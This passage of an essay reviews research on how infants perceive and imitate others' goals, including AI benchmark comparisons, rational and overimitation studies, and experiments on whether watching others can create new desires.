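Amy Skerry, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke combined the mittens with a version of Gergely's experiment. Three-month-olds watched a person reach over an obstacle for an object. Then, with the obstacle gone, they saw either the same arching reach or a direct one. Only babies who had used sticky mittens seemed surprised by the unnecessary arching reach, even though their own experience had taught them nothing about obstacles. Skerry and colleagues concluded that babies already expect efficient action, but cannot apply the expectation until they can tell what a reach is for.

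Shari Liu and colleagues then found in five more experiments that, even without training, babies of this age can expect people to reach efficiently. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* that young infants find an unfamiliar action easier to understand if it has a visible effect on the object, such as changing its colour. So a baby may be able to identify the goal of a reach either from having grasped things or from seeing that a touch makes something happen. When Liu's team pooled their results with Skerry's, the effect was larger in babies who had used the mittens, so practice helps but is not necessary.

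This is a problem for any account on which infants can see a goal only in actions they have performed themselves. But infants may still have goals of their own before they see them in others. By three months a baby has spent weeks sucking, looking around and kicking, and may have learned to move a mobile with one foot. Meltzoff could say that babies generalize from this experience. The expectation of efficiency also need not be innate. Liu and colleagues suggest that babies could learn it by watching people in their first few months.

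Infants pass Woodward's test of seeing goals in other people's actions at five months, but children do not reliably pass outcome devaluation tests, a strict measure of whether their own actions are aimed at goals, until about two years. These ages are not a fair comparison of the two abilities, because Woodward's test requires only looking, and a devaluation test also requires children to adjust to a change in an outcome's value. For a closer match, an experimenter could show infants a person who tires of one food and see whether they expect that person to reach for something else.

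Babies' ability to act and their ability to perceive other people's goals most plausibly develop alongside each other. The experiments show that acting improves this perception, but they have not yet shown much influence in the other direction at this age.

### Giving the tests to machines

Researchers can use a program's prediction errors in place of the looking time they measure in infants. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes a test of whether video models understand physics, in which researchers compute a surprise score for each frame. If a model has learned how objects behave, its surprise score should be lower for a possible event than for an impossible one.

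Gandhi and colleagues applied this method to goals in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, a set of animations in which simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. The program is shown eight videos of an agent behaving consistently, then two possible endings. It gets a point if its largest prediction error is greater for the ending that should be unexpected, so guessing scores 50%. One task is modelled on Woodward's experiment and another on Gergely's. The others test whether the program's predictions tie preferences to individual agents, allow for a goal that has become unreachable, assume less efficiency from an agent that has been taking detours, and reflect that an agent needs a key only when a barrier blocks its way.

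The program can first train on 28,000 simpler episodes, all with expected endings. In some, an agent crosses the grid to a single object, and in others it chooses between two objects right beside it. To pass this version of Woodward's test, the program has to combine what it learned from both kinds of episode and expect the agent to cross the grid to the object it prefers.

Gandhi and colleagues tried three neural networks. Two used behavioural cloning to predict the agent's next movement, and one predicted the next frame of the video. All three were good at predicting efficient routes, but none passed a version of Woodward's test. One of the cloning networks scored 26.3%, well below chance, because it predicted that the agent would return to the old place. The other two usually predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object.

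In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) instead built the idea of a goal into their model. The model treats each agent as having preferences among objects and a level of efficiency, and estimates both from the agent's actions. Suppose its starting estimate counts each of two objects as already chosen once. If the agent then chooses the ball eight times, the model gives a probability of 9/10 that the agent will choose the ball next, wherever the ball is.

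The model also assumes that the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to

e^(βQ),

where Q is minus the cost of reaching the goal by way of that action and β is the agent's efficiency. If one step leads to the goal at a cost of 4 and another at a cost of 6, an agent with β = 1 takes the shorter route about 88% of the time. With β = 0 it chooses at random. After watching an agent wander about, the model lowers its estimate of β and is no longer surprised by a detour.

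This is close to the teleological stance with preferences added, and it scored at least 94.9% on every task. But the researchers supplied its rules for how agents move and plan, and gave it the objects' positions rather than having it find them in the video. They also tuned its measure of surprise on artificial examples. Because those examples resembled the test, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) declined to compare their own results with it in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*. The high scores show that these assumptions are enough to pass the test, but not how a learner could acquire them.

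Neural networks have improved unevenly. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions*, Hein and Diepold tested a video transformer, a network that can relate any part of a video to any other. Bortoletto and colleagues' network, IRENE, receives a description of each object and its position relative to the others. IRENE's scores are the most recent in the table. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements, and its last column shows whether 11-month-olds looked reliably longer at the unexpected ending.

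| Task | Three original networks | Video transformer | IRENE | Bayesian model | Infants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps to the same object | 26.3–48.3 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 | Yes |
| Preference belongs to one agent | 48.2–50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 | No |
| Preferred object out of reach | 74.0–81.6 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 | No |
| Agent takes the efficient path | 92.8–99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 94.9 | Yes |
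| Agent was inefficient before | 50.1–73.8 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 | No |
| Key used only when needed | 67.0–79.9 | 84.7 | 71.5 | 98.5 | No |

IRENE is better than the earlier networks at telling agents apart, but it performs at chance on the version of Woodward's test that the video transformer mostly passes. Neither has anything like a general understanding of goals. Both are small, specialized networks, so their scores are weak evidence about the large general-purpose models of 2026.

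Stojnić and colleagues showed the animations over Zoom to 58 infants, with 47 to 49 in each task. The infants expected an agent to keep to the same object, though only just reliably, and to take an efficient path, which is impressive given that they were watching plain shapes from above. They showed no reliable difference on the other four tasks, perhaps partly because of the tasks' design. In the task about individual preferences, for example, a new agent appeared only in the expected ending and may have attracted attention just by being new.

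A model can therefore score high on the benchmark without thinking like an infant. Stojnić and colleagues measured how closely each of the three original networks matched the infants' looking times across the six tasks, and a dummy model that always registered no surprise came closer than all three. The Bayesian model gives the "right" answer on four tasks where the infants gave no clear answer, so it matches psychologists' theory of infants better than it matches these infants' looking times.

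Treger and Ullman asked whether a network would learn more easily if it already knew which things are animate. In their version of Woodward's task, which uses still pictures, a person or animal goes to the same object as before, even if that object has moved, while an inanimate thing such as a suitcase returns to the same place. A network given the label "animate" or "inanimate" for each actor learned to predict this perfectly from 320 examples. An otherwise identical network without the labels reached about 80%, and 87% with four times as many examples. In a harder version with new actors, the network with labels was again perfect. The one without them reached only 65%, although its input showed how each actor had just behaved.

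The labels didn't describe what animate things do, so the network still had to learn that animate things follow objects. But the labels did identify which actors were animate, including the new ones. An infant has to work this out without labels, perhaps by noticing which things start moving by themselves.

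## Does a copier copy the movement or the goal?

A child who sees that an adult wants to switch on a lamp can copy the adult's movement or find another way to turn it on. If the adult presses the switch with a finger, the child will probably do the same whether they are copying the movement or the goal. Researchers therefore study cases where the child has options the adult lacked, or where the adult fails.

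Suppose an adult holding a blanket closed with both hands switches on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. An infant whose hands are free then gets the lamp. If infants copy movements, the infant should use her forehead. If she only wants the light, she should use her hand, which is easier. She might also consider the adult's reasons, and use her forehead only if the adult could have used a hand and chose not to.

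Showing a child an adult's failed attempt also helps distinguish these possibilities. A child who copies movements should repeat the failure, while a child who reproduces results has no result to reproduce. A child who completes the action must have either worked out what the adult was trying to do or discovered the action from the object itself.

### Finishing what an adult failed to do

In the best-known test of this question, published by Meltzoff in 1995, 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do simple things with unfamiliar objects. For example, the adult tried to pull apart a toy shaped like a dumbbell, but one hand slipped off the end each time. When the children got the toys, they completed these actions about as often as children who had seen the adult succeed, and more often than children who had seen neither. In a second experiment, a mechanical device made the same movements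 as the adult, and the children rarely completed the action.

*The direct perception hypothesis* (Froese and Leavens, 2014) cites the study as evidence that children of this age emulate goals. The children can't have been copying the adult's exact movements, since those movements failed. But watching someone tug at a toy also draws attention to its ends, and a child who tugs at them may find by accident that they come off. The device should have drawn attention to the same places, but it didn't prompt the action. This counts against the explanation, unless the children were less interested in machines.

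### A lamp and a forehead

In an earlier study, Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who leaned forward and lit up a box by touching it with his forehead. A week later, 8 of the 12 infants who had seen this did the same, compared with none of those who had not. Meltzoff concluded that infants copy the means as well as the end.

Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, asked why the infants had not just used their hands. They suggested that the infants might have noticed that the adult's hands were free and assumed she had a good reason to use her head. In their test of this idea, an adult said she was cold and asked for a blanket. With some infants she held it around herself with both hands, and with others she left her hands visibly free. She then lit a lamp with her forehead three times, and the infants got the lamp a week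 later.

Nine of 13 infants (69%) used their foreheads when the adult's hands had been free, but only 3 of 14 (21%) did when her hands had been occupied. The team published these figures in 2002; the 2001 report gives 75% and 27%. Of the 11 infants who did not copy the adult with occupied hands, 6 pointed at her, often smiling or giggling, so they had probably not forgotten what she did. Gergely and his colleagues called this rational imitation. On their account, infants copy an action only if it seems the most sensible way for them, too, to reach the goal.

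This account fits less well with the fact that every infant also touched the lamp with a hand, and that 9 of the 12 who used their foreheads had used a hand first. Those nine had already turned on the light before they bent down. Gergely and colleagues suggest that they wanted to find out what advantage the head might have, or to remind the adult of her funny action. In either case, turning on the light cannot have been their only goal.

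### Balls, buttons and blankets

Harold Bekkering, one of the three researchers behind the lamp study, later developed a simpler explanation with Markus Paulus and others. They proposed that seeing a movement activates the observer's own version of it, which they call motor resonance, and that a closer match between the two makes copying more likely. Infants who bend down to a lamp on a table usually rest their hands on the table to keep their balance. The adult whose hands were free also had hers on the table, so her posture matched theirs.

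*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes the tests, in which the adult either held her hands in the air or rested each hand on a ball on the table. Infants copied her more when her hands were on the balls, as motor resonance predicts. If they had considered whether she could have used her hands, they should have copied her more when her hands were in the air. In a later experiment, the team positioned the lamp so that infants could reach it with their heads without leaning on their hands, and the difference between the two conditions disappeared.

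The team also fastened the blanket with a large button, which left the adult's hands free but hidden, and again found less copying. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, object that infants may not know what a button does and may have thought the adult was holding the blanket. This is a fair criticism of the button test, but it does not explain the results with the balls.

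A third explanation is that an adult who suddenly wraps herself in a blanket is distracting. In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) first repeated the original result, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. For another group, the adult put on the blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up and played with the infant by kicking a ball. These infants had more time to learn that she could not use her hands, yet 11 of 15 copied her. That is hard to reconcile with rational imitation. It is also hard to reconcile with motor resonance, because her posture still did not match theirs. The team also put red smiley faces on the table to try to distract infants from an adult whose hands were free. Copying fell to 8 of 15, but with so few infants this could have been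 chance.

Heimann and colleagues found no effect of the blanket. They tested 63 infants in a laboratory, at home or at day care, and 46% copied the head touch whether or not the adult's hands were covered. The adult did not pretend to be cold, so the infants had less help understanding why she was wrapped up. They also report that Ildikó Király's team repeated the original study with 34 infants. In that replication, 64.7% copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 23.5% when they were occupied, but the difference was much smaller when the adult did not speak to the infants or look at them.

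*Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?* (Paulus, 2012) argues that infants lack the abilities that rational imitation requires. They would have to know what the adult could have done, relate her body parts to their own, and think about an action that did not happen. In one study, two-and-a-half-year-olds had trouble choosing the right helper, such as a tall person rather than a short one to reach into a high cupboard. But choosing a helper may be harder than noticing a constraint, and one-year-olds already seem to expect an agent that has been jumping over a barrier to stop jumping once the barrier is gone.

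Recordings of brain activity suggest that infants notice whether an adult's hands are free. Langeloh, Buttelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Mu Power in Response to Unusual Actions*, showed infants people using their head or a hand to turn on a lamp or make a box squeak. When the people's hands were free, a brain rhythm that weakens during movement weakened more for head touches than for hand touches. When tape held their hands to the table, there was no difference. If the rhythm only reflected how familiar a movement was, it should have weakened more for hand touches. The researchers think the infants expected a hand and had to revise their prediction, though they accept that the head touches may just have attracted more attention. They also predicted a stronger response to hand touches when the hands were taped down, but did not find one.

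Several laboratories that followed a similar procedure have replicated the original result, so it is probably real. But it depends on posture, how used the infant is to the blanket, and how the adult behaves, and a judgement about what is rational should not change so easily. The result is therefore weak evidence that infants work out the best means to a goal before they copy.

### Do newborns imitate?

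Motor resonance depends on a link between seeing a movement and making it. Infants can learn this link easily for finger movements, because they can see their own fingers, but it is harder for a head touch or a smile, because they cannot see their own faces. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem. Emulation avoids it, because the child only has to make the objects look the way they did in the demonstration.

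If the link is innate, imitation could be one of the first ways a baby acquires new behaviour. Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported in 1977 that newborns copy facial gestures, and some of the babies in this research were 42 minutes old. But newborns also stick out their tongues when something excites them. To check whether they are copying, researchers can show babies two gestures on different occasions and see whether they make each one more often after watching it than after watching the other.

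Heyes describes a 2016 study that tested 100 newborns for imitation at four ages and found none. Meltzoff and others criticized its methods, including how long the researchers recorded the babies' responses. A 2021 analysis of the whole literature concluded that differences in method could not explain the conflicting results. A few laboratories tended to find large effects while most did not, and positive results were more likely to be published. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* lists several studies that did find imitation, including one in which 133 newborns watched someone stick out an index finger. But even this paper found only two studies that had tested whether newborns copy clearly different kinds of movement, such as mouth and head movements. For now, newborn imitation is too doubtful to be the starting point for a theory of how goals develop.

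Heyes argues that babies learn to imitate through simple association. When a parent smiles back at a smiling baby, the baby feels its own smile while seeing someone else's. After enough of these experiences, seeing a smile activates the baby's own smile, without the baby having to recognize that the two look alike. Once it has links for many small movements, it can combine them to copy a movement it has never made.

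Experiments with adults support this. When people watch someone move an index finger, the muscles of their own index finger normally become slightly active. Researchers trained people to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and afterwards seeing an index finger move activated the little finger muscles more. A fixed matching system should not be so easy to retrain, though this does not prove that babies build the original links the same way.

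If Heyes is right, babies need to make a movement themselves before they can copy it, and they need other people who copy them or move in time with them. Imitation could then spread behaviour from one person to another, but could not explain how a baby first came to act. A baby could also copy a smile without knowing what smiling is for.

### Steps that do nothing

Older children often copy actions that have no apparent use. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and children of three and four how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first put the stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then into a hole in the front, which released the reward. When the box was opaque, both children and chimpanzees tended to copy both steps. When it was transparent, they could see that the first step was useless. The chimpanzees then mostly skipped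 that step, but the children still copied it.

Psychologists call this overimitation, and it can be extreme. Froese and Leavens mention a three-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times after seeing an adult twist it 16 times. Five-year-olds overimitate more consistently than three-year-olds, so children do not simply grow out of it as they come to understand objects better.

One explanation, from Derek Lyons and colleagues, is that children assume everything an adult does on purpose helps cause the result. This assumption would be useful because the workings of many tools are hidden. But children can often pick out the useless steps and call them silly, and they may keep performing them even when an experimenter tells them not to. If they knew the steps were useless, a mistake about causes cannot be the whole explanation.

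Another explanation is that children think they are learning how one is supposed to do something. When asked why they copied a useless step, some say things like "I had to do it how they showed me". They also protest when someone else leaves the step out, even after seeing that the other person still gets the reward. This is good evidence that older children treat the steps as a rule. It is less clear whether this is true of younger children, who cannot explain themselves as well.

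Froese and Leavens propose that an action's purpose distracts us from its details. When we see someone reach for a cup, we notice that they want a drink and hardly notice the angle of the wrist. If we can't see what an action is for, we pay more attention to the movement and so copy it more exactly. On this view, children copy more than chimpanzees because so much of what adults do, from table manners to greetings, follows conventions that children haven't learned yet. This explains why a child might notice a pointless step, but not why the child would want to repeat it.

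The contrast between children and chimpanzees is also less sharp than Horner and Whiten's result suggests. Chimpanzees raised by humans have reportedly shown the same pattern as infants in a version of the lamp study, and so have dogs. Some researchers call this rational imitation too. Paulus doubts it, because chimpanzees in other experiments begged for food as readily from people whose arms or legs were tied as from people who could pass it to them.

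Whether children copy a movement also depends on whether it seems to have a further goal. In a study by Malinda Carpenter and colleagues, infants of 14 and 18 months watched an adult make a toy mouse hop or slide across a table. If the mouse ended up in a little house, the infants tended to put it there in their own way. When there was no house, they were much more likely to copy the hopping or sliding, apparently because they took the movement itself to be the goal. A child who copies a useless step may likewise have the goal of doing what the adult did.

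### Three reasons to act

Lopes, Melo and colleagues, in *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, built a program that can copy movements or goals, depending on how it weighs three considerations. It gives each action a score

λB × own preference + λE × observed effect + λI × inferred goal,

and performs the action with the highest score. The first term favours actions that take little effort, the second favours actions that produce the result the demonstrator produced, and the third favours actions that fit what the demonstrator seemed to be trying to do. The three weights add up to 1.

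The program considers every goal the demonstrator might have had and picks the one that makes the demonstration most likely. A goal can be a state, such as the light being on, or include a particular action. Suppose that an adult who only wants the light on would use her head half the time when her hands are free. An adult who wants to use her head would do so every time, so a head touch suggests that using her head was part of the goal. If her hands are occupied, she has to use her head whichever goal she has, so the head touch does not favour either goal.

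Now let the weights be 0.2 for the program's own preference, 0.3 for the effect and 0.5 for the inferred goal. Using a hand is easier, so it gets 1 for preference and the head gets 0. Both turn on the light, so both get 1 for effect. If the adult's hands were free, the head gets 1 for the inferred goal and the hand gets 0. The totals are

head: 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8

hand: 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5,

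so the program uses its head. If the adult's hands were occupied, both actions fit the goal equally well and get 1. The head still scores 0.8 but the hand now scores 1, so the program uses its hand. Reducing the weight on the inferred goal to 0.1, and raising the weight on the effect to 0.7, would make the program use its hand in both cases.

The full program chooses at random between equally likely goals, so the researchers ran it 1,000 times in each condition. It reproduced the difference between free and occupied hands as long as the inferred goal had some weight. This worked without any built-in advantage to using the head, which Gergely's team thought infants might assume. Touching the lamp with the head was enough of a goal, even if the light played no part in it.

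Lopes and colleagues also simulated Horner and Whiten's boxes. With an opaque box, the program had no information that it could skip the first hole, so it always used both holes. With a transparent box, it copied the useless step more often when the inferred goal had more weight. The researchers suggest that children and chimpanzees might differ only in this weight. However, they chose the weights themselves, and they acknowledge that the model does not explain why children would care so much about doing what the demonstrator intended.

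If the model gives no weight to the effect and increasing weight to the inferred goal, the program at first does nothing, then turns on the light with its hand, and finally uses its head. In the middle stage it appears to want the light, although it is only copying the adult in the least tiring way. An experimenter who sees a child reproduce a result should therefore not assume that the child wanted the result for its own sake.

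### How adults switch

Lopes's model has no rule for setting its weights. In a 2020 paper, Caroline Charpentier, Kiyohito Iigaya and John O'Doherty studied how adults set theirs. Their volunteers watched another person choose between slot machines that paid out tokens in three colours. Only one colour was worth money at a time, and which one changed without warning. The person they watched knew the valuable colour, but the volunteers did not. The machines contained different mixtures of colours, and one machine was unavailable on each turn.

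A volunteer could imitate by choosing the machine the other person had recently chosen. Alternatively, the volunteer could work out which colour the person wanted, then choose the available machine with the most tokens of that colour. If the person seemed to want blue tokens and their favourite machine was now unavailable, only the second strategy would determine which of the others to pick.

The researchers found that people used both strategies and gave more weight to whichever was more reliable at the time. Activity in several brain regions, including part of the prefrontal cortex, tracked how reliable goal inference was. A second, preregistered brain-imaging study confirmed the main results.

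These adults wanted money from the start, and they learned from watching someone else which token would bring it. We therefore cannot tell from the study whether they would have come to want blue tokens for their own sake.

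## Can watching someone make the observer want something new?

Watching other people can teach us new ways to get what we already want, as it taught Charpentier's volunteers which tokens to collect for money. It is harder to show that watching can also make us want something for its own sake that we did not care about before.

Suppose a boy has no interest in bottle tops, so his reward function gives them a value of zero. He sees a girl working hard to collect them, and he might conclude that he could swap them for sweets. If he thinks a swap would work half the time and values sweets at 10, each top is now worth 0.5 × 10, or 5, to him as a means. Only his transition function has changed. Alternatively, the value of the top itself in his reward function might have risen from 0 to 5. He collects bottle tops either way, but if he finds out that nobody will swap them, he should lose interest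 in the first case and carry on in the second.

Rigoli calls the second case imitative incentive learning. The observer infers what someone else is after and comes to want it for its own sake. Unlike conditioned reinforcement, in which something gains value by coming before a reward, this only requires the observer to see someone pursue the thing. Rigoli speculates that it evolved because people who want the same things have a reason to work together. They also have a reason to fight when those things are scarce.

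### Simpler explanations

Rigoli illustrates the idea with an animal that watches another press a lever to turn on a light. The observer then gets a chain that turns on the same light. If it pulls the chain, it cannot just be copying the movement it saw.

The observer might still want the light only as a means, perhaps because it has learned that the light leads to food. To rule this out, experimenters can use something that has never led to anything good, or make the food worthless and see whether the observer still wants the light. They also need to check that the observer did not want the light before, because watching might only have revived an old desire.

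Social motives are harder to exclude. A child may take up a friend's game to spend time with the friend, to fit in or to show off. Rigoli looks for cases where people pursue the other person's goal when alone. This helps, but a child who plays the game alone may be practising for the friend's next visit.

### Bandura's doll

In 1961 Albert Bandura and colleagues had nursery-school children watch an adult attack an inflatable doll. Nobody rewarded or punished the adult. The children later attacked the doll more than children who had not watched anyone. Rigoli suggests that they might have inferred that the adult wanted to damage the doll, and adopted that goal. They attacked the doll in what Rigoli calls a "non-social environment", where they had nobody to impress.

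However, Bandura's team kept an experimenter in the room, doing paperwork in a corner, because some children would not stay alone. The children also repeated things the adult had shouted, even though shouting could not damage the doll. This looks more like copying a performance than adopting the goal of damaging the doll. A better test would have left the children alone with the doll and given them a new way to damage it.

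In a 1963 version, children watched a film in which the attacker was either rewarded or punished. Those who saw a reward became more aggressive than a control group, and those who saw a punishment became less aggressive. Rigoli interprets this as the children learning what attacking a doll leads to, which is a change in the transition function. A follow-up by Bandura supports this interpretation. When he offered children rewards for showing what they had seen, those who had watched a punished attacker could reproduce about as much as the others, so they had learned the actions but held back.

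A few studies have asked whether children come to want a signal after watching others receive it along with a reward. In a 1976 study by Arenson, preschool children watched others perform a task that turned on a green light and earned a reward. The observers later chose the action that turned on the light more often than children who had not seen this, even though it earned them no reward. But they may have chosen it because they hoped the reward would follow. Rigoli points out that nobody has tested whether children in such an experiment still want the light after the reward has lost its value.

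### Catching a goal from someone else

Social psychologists have studied a similar effect in adults, called goal contagion. In 2004, Henk Aarts and colleagues had volunteers read about either a person trying to earn money or something else. Volunteers who read about the person trying to earn money then pursued money more themselves, but only if they already cared about it.

Rigoli concludes that the story activated a goal that some readers already had, and that the result for the other readers counts against imitative incentive learning. That result is only weak evidence, because the volunteers read one short story about a stranger and had all had years to form an opinion about money. The effect itself is also uncertain, since Hilmar Brohmer and colleagues judged the evidence for goal contagion inconclusive in a 2021 meta-analysis.

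Mona Garvert and colleagues found in 2015 that people's preferences can move towards someone else's. Their volunteers first chose between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later. They then made similar choices for another person, and learned after each choice what that person preferred. When they chose for themselves again, their choices had become more like the other person's.

A common formula for the present value of a delayed reward is

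amount / (1 + k × delay),

where k measures impatience. If k is 0.02 per day, £20 in 30 days is worth £12.50 now, so it beats £10 today. If k rises to 0.05, the same £20 is worth only £8. A patient person could therefore switch to the £10 after spending time with an impatient one, without wanting anything they had not wanted before. They would only mind waiting more.

Rigoli also notes that the feedback may have acted as approval or disapproval. A volunteer who chose the later reward and learned that the other person would have taken the earlier one might have felt criticized. The volunteers' preferences could then have changed through ordinary reward and punishment. To avoid this, researchers need to show people someone else's choices without judging their own.

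### Another person's choice as a reward

*The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020) came closer to this. Volunteers chose repeatedly between two abstract symbols and won or lost a point each time. In the first experiment, one symbol won 70% of the time and the other 30%. On some turns, the volunteers saw which symbol another player chose, but not the result. They thought this player was another volunteer, but a computer made the choices. A "skilled" player picked the better symbol 80% of the time and an "unskilled" one 20%.

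The researchers compared three ways in which another player's choice might affect the observer. It might only nudge the observer's next decision. The observer might instead work out what the other player values, as in inverse reinforcement learning, and use that to choose. Or the choice might directly raise the value the observer gives to the chosen option, which the researchers call value shaping. In this model, when the other player picks option d, its value changes from Q(d) to

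Q(d) + α × [1 − Q(d)],

where α is a learning rate for imitation. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with the reward fixed at 1, so the observer learns as if the other player's choice were a reward. If an option starts at zero and α is 0.2, its value rises to 0.2 after one such choice, 0.36 after two and 0.488 after three.

The other player's choices influenced volunteers beyond their next decision, as they should if they changed a stored value. This rules out a simple nudge, which should have worn off by then. The model in which observers work out the other player's values also predicted a lasting influence, but value shaping fitted the data better. Najar and colleagues estimated that value shaping best described about 90% of people who watched a skilled player in the first experiment (24 volunteers) and virtually all of them in the second (44 volunteers). In a third dataset, with 302 people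 and real recorded choices, the figure was 53%.

The experiment does not seem to show that the volunteers started to want whatever the other player wanted. Najar and colleagues write that value shaping would lead people to adopt others' preferences as their own. Rigoli objects that Q is the value of choosing a symbol, which can rise because someone expects the symbol to win more points. This objection seems right, because the symbols always stood for points, so a volunteer had every reason to treat another player's choice as a tip.

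The volunteers' selectivity also suggests that they did not simply take over what the other player seemed to want. If they had, the other player's skill should not have mattered so much, but when that player was unskilled, a model in which people ignored the player's choices fitted best. The volunteers never saw the other player's results, and Najar and colleagues suggest that they judged skill by checking the choices against their own experience. In their model, imitation starts at zero, increases when the other player picks the option the observer already thinks is best, and decreases when the player picks the other one. This version fitted both of the first two experiments better than one with a fixed rate of imitation. In the third dataset, people imitated the better player more only if they had also been told the players' scores on an intelligence test.

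Rigoli does not mention that volunteers in the experiment, after seeing the other player's choice, had to make the same choice before they could continue. They were therefore practising the choice as well as watching it, and practice might make someone more likely to repeat it.

Najar and colleagues acknowledge that their task cannot show exactly what changed. Watching might have added a bonus to the reward function, raised the stored value of an action, or just made the action more likely. All three have the same effect when each trial ends after one choice. In a task with several steps, someone who wanted the symbol itself should find new routes to it, while someone who had only learned to favour one action should not. Experimenters could also tell participants that the symbols no longer earn points and see whether they still prefer the one the other player chose.

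### Six children who came to want plastic discs

Rigoli considers a series of experiments with young children the best evidence so far for imitative incentive learning. In *The Emergence of Conditioned Reinforcement from Observation*, Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008) studied six children aged three to five, using small plastic discs for five of them and pieces of string for the sixth.

The researchers first checked that the children did not care about these objects. In tasks the children could already do, they sometimes got a favourite food for each correct answer and sometimes a disc or string. The food kept them answering correctly, but the discs and string did not. The researchers also tried to teach the children something new, giving a disc or string for correct answers and a spoken correction for wrong ones. The discs and string did not help them learn.

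Each child then sat beside a peer, and both worked on a different task. A partition hid the peer's work, but the child could see the peer receive discs or string. The child received none, however well they did. This continued until the child repeatedly asked for the objects or tried to take them from the peer.

When the researchers repeated the original tests, all six children now worked for the discs or string in the familiar tasks, and learned new things when these were the only reward.

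Rigoli had good reason to be impressed by this. The objects had no effect at first, and the researchers never exchanged them for food or anything else the children liked. The children also worked for them in tasks other than the one they had done beside the other child, so they were not copying what that child did. They also tried to ask for the discs or grab them, which suggests that they wanted the discs and had not just formed a habit of answering correctly.

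The children in the experiment were working while they observed, and got nothing for it while the child next to them got discs. Rigoli says instead that they did nothing while they observed, and relies on this to rule out conditioned reinforcement. The children may have taken the discs as a sign of having done well. If so, a child who later worked for discs may have wanted to feel successful, or to please the adult who gave them out.

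The researchers waited until each child asked for the objects or tried to take them, so every child was bound to show an interest before the final tests. The final result is still informative because this did not guarantee that the objects would help the children learn. But we cannot tell from it how many children would come to want a disc after watching for a fixed time.

### Wanting what others have

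Another possibility is that children wanted the discs because they could not have them. *Peer presence and the emergence of conditioned reinforcement from observation* tested this with three preschoolers who did not work for strings or toothpicks. An experimenter first put these in a cup in front of an empty chair next to the child and did not let the child have them. The experimenter then did the same with another child present. The children worked for the objects only after the second procedure, so being denied them was not enough. However, the procedure with the other child always came second, when the children had already been denied the objects for longer.

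Singer-Dudek, Chang and Longano asked whether it matters who gets the objects. Over at least eight sessions, three preschoolers watched an adult receive something they could not have, and then they watched another child receive it. They came to want it only after watching the child. This is a small piece of evidence that people adopt ends more readily from someone similar to themselves, which Rigoli lists as an open question. Another possible explanation is that children accept that adults have things they don't, but object when another child does.

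The effect does not seem to require an adult. When a machine dropped metal washers into another child's cup, with no adult experimenter present, three four-year-olds came to work for washers. This makes it less likely that they wanted the washers only to please an adult. The washers still worked as rewards in their classroom six to ten weeks later, so the effect can last.

Watching someone receive praise does not seem to be necessary either. In *Observational Stimulus Control on Establishing Conditioned Reinforcement for Looking at Books*, Chang began with four children who could read some words but did not much like looking at books. They watched another child read books and get praise, but got neither books nor praise. After books had become rewarding, three of the four learned to read new words faster. Chang then left out the praise for another six children. They worked on the same task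 as another child, who got books for correct answers while the six got none. All six became more interested in books and learned new words faster.

Chang suggests that being denied something may also explain older results that psychologists attributed to seeing someone rewarded. The same doubt applies to Rigoli's interpretation, which requires a child to infer that the other child is trying to get the discs. But in Greer and Singer-Dudek's experiment, a partition hid the other child's efforts, so the observer mainly saw someone being given discs. The observer might have wanted them out of envy or a sense of unfairness, without thinking about the other child's goal.

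We could separate these explanations by varying how the other child behaves. In one version, the child works eagerly for the discs, and in another, the child gets just as many but pushes them away. If observers adopt other people's ends, only the eager child should make them want discs. If they dislike being left out, they might want discs in both versions. Another group could watch the eager child without doing a task or being refused anything. If these observers also came to want discs, it would be much harder to explain the effect by the refusal.

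The disc experiments give fairly good evidence that a child can come to want a previously neutral object after seeing another child get it, but much weaker evidence that this happens because the child takes over the other child's goal. The samples are tiny, and much of the work comes from a small group of collaborators.

### Girard on borrowed desire

The French literary critic René Girard had made a much bolder claim in his 1961 book *Deceit, Desire, and the Novel*. He argued that people have basic needs of their own, such as hunger, but learn most of their other desires from a model. Don Quixote, for example, wants to be a perfect knight because he has read about the knight Amadis.

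Don Quixote and Amadis can never compete, because Amadis is fictional. But if someone's model is a brother or a colleague, they may both want something that only one of them can have. Each then sees the other's interest as further proof that the thing is worth having. Girard observed that children will quarrel over toys even when there are enough identical ones for everyone. Children in the disc experiments also tried to take discs from each other, which fits his account.

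Girard's theory differs from Rigoli's in what the imitator ultimately wants. Girard thought that people want the object because they want to be like the model, who seems to have something they lack, and that getting the object often disappoints them. On that view, the object is closer to a means than an end. Someone who stops admiring the model should therefore lose interest in the object, whereas their interest could outlast the admiration if they had adopted the object as an end.

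Girard developed the theory from novels and later from myths, which can illustrate how people borrow desires but are not evidence of how often they do. Not every desire can be borrowed, since someone has to want a thing first. Conditioned reinforcement is one possible explanation for that first desire.

### Byrnes on approval

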